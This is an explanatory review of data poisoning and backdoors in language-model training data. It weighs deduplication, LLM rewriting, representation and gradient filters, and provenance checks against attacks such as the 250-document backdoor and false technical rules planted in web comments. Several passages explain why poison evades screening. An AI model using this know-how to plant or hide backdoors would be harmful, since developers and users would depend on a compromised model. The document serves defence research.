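Deduplication works only if the attacker repeats text. A public web archive had stored 179 copies of pages from one activist's site, and 124 of them repeated other pages. Two tools that generate new text for each request or address had only 16 duplicates among their 525 stored pages. One page of such generated nonsense has already reached FineWeb, a published training dataset with hundreds of millions of pages. The tool that made it was designed to waste crawlers' time, not to plant a backdoor.

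Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed most of the poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions. About two thirds of the false or biased claims survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps a document's claims.

### The cost of a dedicated filter

A poison filter would have to run on the whole collection. If the filter uses representations, as the nearest-neighbour filter for image-caption data does, the developer would have to train one model to find the poison and another on the remaining data.

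A small model could reduce the computation needed for training, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 600 million parameters needs about a twentieth of the computation of one with 13 billion to train on the same text. Souly and colleagues found that models of both sizes learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but the small ones trained on at most 24 billion tokens. It is unclear whether a small model would also learn the backdoor from 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, or whether the poisoned documents would then stand out in its representations.

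Gradient filters have a different problem. They need a separate gradient for each document, whereas training adds up the gradients of many. A full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model contains 7 billion numbers, so storing one for each of a billion documents is impractical. GradSentry, one of the fine-tuning filters, avoids this by using only part of the output layer. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one processor would need 230 to 580 days to filter a billion documents, and a thousand processors would need less than a day. Web pages are usually longer than the short questions and answers in GradSentry's tests, so the real time would be higher. Li's influence method takes about 14 seconds per example, so one processor would need more than 440 years for the same billion documents.

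GradSentry's speed might therefore be acceptable to a large developer. Its accuracy is a greater concern. The tests covered only poison that contains a fixed phrase, and at its worst false-positive rate on clean data, 10.6%, GradSentry would discard 106 million of every billion clean documents.

### Current practice and guidance

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes routine screening of training data. The developers blocked known malicious websites, filtered out repetitive text and removed near-duplicates. They then used specially trained models to score each document for qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence and safety. These checks may remove gibberish or openly harmful text. But a document that calmly presents a false technical rule, like those by Hu and colleagues, could score well on everything except accuracy, and a scoring model may not detect that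 the rule is false.

When NIST released an earlier edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence against attempts to mislead or poison their systems. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report has cited the 250-document result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk.

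Several researchers recommend paying more attention to provenance (where each document came from and who could have changed it). Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Graf and colleagues propose separating visitors' comments from a page's main text and flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find text that visitors have added. Limiting the number of documents from each website would do little against Graf and colleagues' attack, because the comments are spread over many sites.

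Checking where documents came from can reveal poison that looks normal, but only if the model developer knows which sources to distrust. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found output in the web archive from three sites whose addresses activists had disclosed on Reddit, so a model developer could have blocked those sites. But 88.5% of the archived documents came from two other sites, run by the developer of another tool, and no post in the researchers' data disclosed those two sites. An attacker planting a secret backdoor would also have no reason to disclose the sites used. Trusted sources can be tampered with too. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to enter a published copy.

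Because data screening may miss poison, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what the agent can access. Neither measure requires finding the poisoned documents or knowing the trigger.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers could measure their own exposure to poisoning by planting harmless backdoors in their training data at different rates. Because the developers know which documents they planted, the same test could measure a filter's recall at realistic scale. The results would apply only to the kinds of poison they planted.
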